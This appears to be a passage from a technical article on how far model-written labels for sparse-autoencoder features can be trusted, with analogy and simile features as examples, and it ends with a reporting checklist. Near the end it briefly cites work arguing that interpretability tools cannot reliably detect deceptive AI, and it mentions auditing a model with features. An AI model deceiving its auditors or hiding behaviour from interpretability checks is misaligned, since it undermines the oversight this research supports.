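If "Germany" has a probability of 97.3% and "France" 0.5%, D is about 5.3. If steering changes these to 50% and 30%, D falls to 0.5, but "Germany" is still the top answer, so the original study would have recorded no effect. A steady decline in D that begins well before zero would suggest that the model normally uses the features, while an effect that appears only at −80 would look more like damage. The same feature changes should leave the model's predictions on unrelated text nearly unchanged.

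Passing all these tests would show that the four features help the model complete analogies. Showing that a feature represents the relation between the words would take a different kind of experiment. For example, the answer to "fast is to slow as big is to" is "small", and if "slow" is replaced with "quick", the answer becomes "large". Neither prompt names its relation, and both answers are adjectives of size. Researchers could find the features that differ at the final "to", exchange them between the two prompts and see whether the answers swap. If they did, the researchers could try the same features in prompts with "hot" or "happy" in place of "big", to check that they had transferred a relation rather than just the words "small" and "large". The simile interventions tested only whether similes became more or less prominent, which is a less specific prediction.

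## What a model-written label can be relied on for

The labels in the study of analogies in Gemma-2-2B were weak grounds for choosing which features to suppress, but they would have been adequate for listing features to test. How much evidence a label needs depends on how it will be used and which kind of mistake would do the most harm.

### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose a feature responds only to similes. The label "figurative language" is too broad, because the feature is inactive on metaphors. "Similes about animals" is too narrow, because it leaves out "her eyes shine like stars". "The word 'like'" is at the wrong level of abstraction. It describes a word instead of a meaning, so it includes "I like tea" and leaves out similes with "as".

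A label that is too broad has low precision, because many texts that fit it don't activate the feature. One that is too narrow has low recall, because many texts that activate the feature don't fit it. A label at the wrong level can lower both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses a neuron that responds to pictures of pets to show why a tester needs both measures. The label "animal" has perfect recall and the label "dog" has perfect precision, though both are wrong. Of the 18 scoring metrics in the paper, only five reliably distinguished a correct label from one that was too broad or too narrow. The five included F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but not AUC, which some researchers use for detection scores.

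The structured labels of Boggust and colleagues require an explainer to choose a level: a symbol (an exact string), a lexeme (a word in all its forms) or a field (a category of meaning). In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus one near miss that shouldn't. They did at least as well with structured labels as with unstructured ones on 9 of 12 features.

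An ordinary label misled one participant because it included too much. The feature was active on forms of "expected to", but its label added that the phrase indicates anticipation. The participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it strongly activated the feature. A label such as "comparisons using the word 'like'" could mislead a reader in the same way if the word alone activates the feature.

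### An early audit, and results since

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* provides the most direct early evidence about labels, from an audit of those GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

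The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Their average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. So the labels were informative, but about a third of the activations they predicted didn't happen, and they missed half of the actual activations. GPT-4's original scores didn't help identify the better labels. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, partly because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

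The audit includes an early example of how testing a label on random negatives can inflate its score. GPT-4's score was based on five excerpts with high activation and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", the mistake can affect the score only when a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

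One of the audited labels was "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron was active on "most people", which is not a comparison, but failed to activate as predicted on the comparison "She is the most talented artist in the group". Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", was also active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that didn't follow "on". The explainer had apparently described the topic of the top excerpts and overlooked the preceding "on".

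The researchers also tested whether the labels could identify the neurons a model uses for a task. In tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is", they copied neurons' activations from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except in tasks with numbers. Neurons chosen by their measured activity on the relevant words had a much larger effect.

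These results are for single neurons and a 2023 explainer, and labels have improved since. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new texts from the labels of SAE features and measured how often the texts activated the matching feature. Across six layers of three models, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 16–38%, and its GPT-5 labels 19–54%. They then trained an explainer on this kind of feedback, which raised the range to 27–58%, so even the best labels often led to texts that didn't activate the feature.

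Two examples show different labelling errors. A default label described one feature as web development and programming instructions, which was too broad because the feature responded to Dart, a programming language. GPT-5 labelled another feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s". This label was at the wrong level, since a sentence full of such verbs had no effect, while a list of invented film titles containing "Hates" activated the feature strongly.

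However, this test favours narrow labels. The list of titles isn't enough to tell whether the feature activates only on film titles or on the word "Hates" anywhere. The label "similes with 'like'" would pass even for a feature that responds to every kind of comparison, so the test also needs a measure of recall.

### When language models both write and judge labels

In most of these tests, one language model writes the label and another decides which texts fit it. There is no independent record of what a feature means, so a mistake that both models tend to make can go unnoticed. The feature's activations provide an outside check, because the second model's score drops when it predicts activity that doesn't occur. But this check works only if the test includes near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble what the label describes but don't activate the feature.

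Labelling and scoring models both tend to be biased toward meaningful themes over spelling patterns. The Llama feature for "as" that Neuronpedia labels "comparison or simile" may be an example, since a scoring model shown a few similes with "as" could easily accept that label.

Researchers sometimes build this preference into the instructions. Wang and colleagues asked their explainer for a semantic or functional pattern "rather than a list of isolated trigger words", which suited their purpose of comparing interpretations of whole passages. But if a feature responds only to the word "like", an explainer given that instruction would be unlikely to label it that way, and a test on four active and four inactive passages might not expose the mistake.

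The judge's instructions can also hide errors. Meng and colleagues asked a model whether each new label agreed with a reference label, and told it to accept the pair if the two concepts were directly associated or if one included the other. By that rule, "similes with 'like'" agrees with "figurative language", so the test can't detect a label that is too broad or too narrow.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*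 (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, called a decision model, even at high effort.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to the value of agreement. Suppose that each of two explainers is right about 60% of features, independently of the other. Both are then right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If their wrong labels match in only 5% of cases, an agreed label is right 98% of the time:

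0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16 × 0.05) = 0.98

If two explainers' wrong labels match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the chance that an agreed label is right falls to 79%. It falls further, to 74%, if the same features are hard for both explainers, so that both are right on 50% of features and both are wrong on 30%. The 60% may not carry over to labels, because explainers write free text instead of choosing from a list, but matching errors would still lower the chance that an agreed label is right.

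*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a design that removes some of the circularity. Two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's. The passages used for writing labels and for testing them come from separate articles, and some of the negatives come from features with similar decoder directions, as in EleutherAI's earlier attempt. These harder negatives probably matter more than having a different model test the labels, because a mistake shared by both models would lower the score on them.

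### What three experts found in 16,384 features

Another remedy is to have experts diagnose why a feature's labels fail, using a system that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built in *DECODE*. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, apparently the same SAE that contains Neuronpedia's "metaphors and analogies in the text" feature. Each feature had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score, which measures whether the label is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones.

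The system also calculates how far the three explainers agree. It splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The score is

S = (1/3) Σ_k [(n_k − 1)/2 × W_k]

Here n_k is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k. W_k is the total weight of the group's phrases, and the weights of each label's phrases add up to 1. If two explainers write "similes" and the third writes "vivid imagery", S is 1/3. If all three write "similes", S is 1, whether the feature responds to similes or only to the word "like".

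Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. Each assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | the labels fit the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
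| Noisy activation | the passages have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | the labels omit a pattern in spelling or wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | the labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, about half of the features have good labels, and most of the others have no pattern for a label to describe, so a better explainer would not fix them. But more than 99% of each column comes from the classifier, which was not very accurate. On a reference set of 233 features, the experts' judgments had an F1 (averaged over the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers. The large disagreement over missed syntax is a particular problem here, because a "like" feature whose labels mention only similes belongs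 in that category.

The reference set is also somewhat circular, because one of the paper's authors decided the correct categories after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own choices.

The experts were still better than the scores at identifying noisy features. When the DECODE team sorted features by their scores alone, they classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and put only 10% in the right category. In the experts' sessions, 67 to 87% were categorised correctly. Combining all three experts' judgements raised the overall F1 from about 0.4 to 0.62, mainly because the experts had together examined every feature in the reference set. Voting on features that several experts had examined added little.

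Some errors were visible only when an expert compared two features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another was active only on "state". The second feature's label was accurate, but it didn't show that the first feature left that word out. An SAE could divide similes just as arbitrarily, and each feature's label could still look fine.

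The study did not test agreement between explainers separately from the other evidence, so its results don't show how often an agreed label was right. Agreement may also bias the people who check labels. The expert who read the agreed phrases before the passages later reversed three judgments, which the team attributes to anchoring. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem. Disagreement between explainers, as with the three labels for feature 12558, is a useful sign that a label needs checking. Agreement is reasonable evidence that the passages share an obvious theme, but much weaker evidence that the feature depends on that theme.

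### Matching the check to the use

| Use of the label | Error that matters most | Check that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Too narrow, so a search misses the feature | Search by text as well, and read the passages |
| Describing a dataset | Too broad or at the wrong level | Annotate the texts for the concept directly |
| Naming a step in a circuit | Wrong level, such as a phrase taken for a relation | Test the step with matched prompts and interventions |
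| Steering | Right about the input, wrong about the effect | Measure the output against matched features |
| Concluding that something is absent | Too narrow, or no label at all | No check of labels alone |

Labels are hardest to replace for finding candidate features. At one minute per feature, roughly the pace of the DECODE experts, reading an SAE with 131,072 features would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Searching the labels takes seconds, and if a label is too broad, the researcher loses only the time needed to reject the feature. The features found this way still need testing on new text. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that label scores measure the quality of the description and don't control for the thousands of features searched, some of which will fit by chance.

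**Describing a dataset** can work even with quite unreliable labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that used SAE features to find out what predicts interest in news headlines. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can annotate the headlines for that concept and stop using the feature. If a "similes" feature were most active in popular book reviews, for example, they could mark the similes in every review, including any the feature had missed, and check whether popular reviews had more.

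Peng and colleagues contrast discovering unknown concepts with tasks where the concept is known in advance, such as detection or steering. In those tasks, a feature's errors directly affect the result, and simpler methods have often done better. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did not beat those using Gemma-2-9B's activations directly. Anyone looking for an analogy feature already has the concept, so the case for discovery supports using labels to find features, but not using those features to detect analogy.

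**Naming a step in a circuit** requires a more precise label, because one wrong name can make a feature that simply responds to wording look like a step in reasoning. Boggust and colleagues note that even recent circuit studies have needed skilled people to relabel the features. These people should read the passages that activate a feature before they see its existing label, and the interventions should be designed so that their results could prove the new name wrong.

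**Steering** depends on what a feature does to the output, which a label written from activating passages may not describe. A study by He and colleagues found that this gap can grow with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, their labels for features in a layer 90% of the way through the model still predicted what activated those features, but predicted their effects less well than at any other depth tested. A researcher who wants more similes in a model's writing should therefore count similes in the output and compare the result with steering other features equally hard. Asking the model for similes is also worth trying, since prompting has done better than SAE steering in tests with many concepts.

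Concluding from labels that a model lacks something requires more reliable labels than any other use. Suppose a model has three features for some behaviour, each with a 50% chance of a recognisable label. A search of the labels would miss all three 12.5% of the time if the labelling errors were independent, and more often if the explainer made the same mistake on each. The SAE may also lack a feature for something the model represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable, since the layer, the SAE's size or the dataset could be wrong. Researchers have also shown that language models can produce misleading labels.

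*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if a model makes no attempt to hide its thoughts. Features can still contribute to a safety audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using SAE features, along with other interpretability methods, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. A feature used this way can suggest something to investigate, and a false lead does limited harm. An auditor who wants to report that a behaviour is absent could first run the same search on behaviours the model is known to have. If the search finds only 12 of 20 known behaviours, its failure to find another behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

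### What to report about an analogy feature

Anyone who claims to have found an analogy feature should report:

- **The feature:** the model, layer, SAE, width, feature number and activation density, and any features with similar directions.
- **The claim:** whether the feature is supposed to respond to comparison words, respond to comparison, represent a relation or help to transfer one.
- **The search:** how many features it covered, how the researchers chose this one, and which texts they kept back for testing.
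- **The label:** every label available for the feature, with the explainer, the method and the passages behind each, and whether a person read the passages first.
- **The score:** precision and recall, the kind of negatives, and the range over several draws of passages, since scores for single features are unstable.
- **The wording test:** activations on comparisons with and without cue words, and on cue words with and without comparisons.
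- **The causal test:** the strength and position of each intervention, the change in probabilities, and the results for matched features and for prompts that aren't analogies.
- **The failures:** comparisons that the feature missed and other texts that activated it, with examples.
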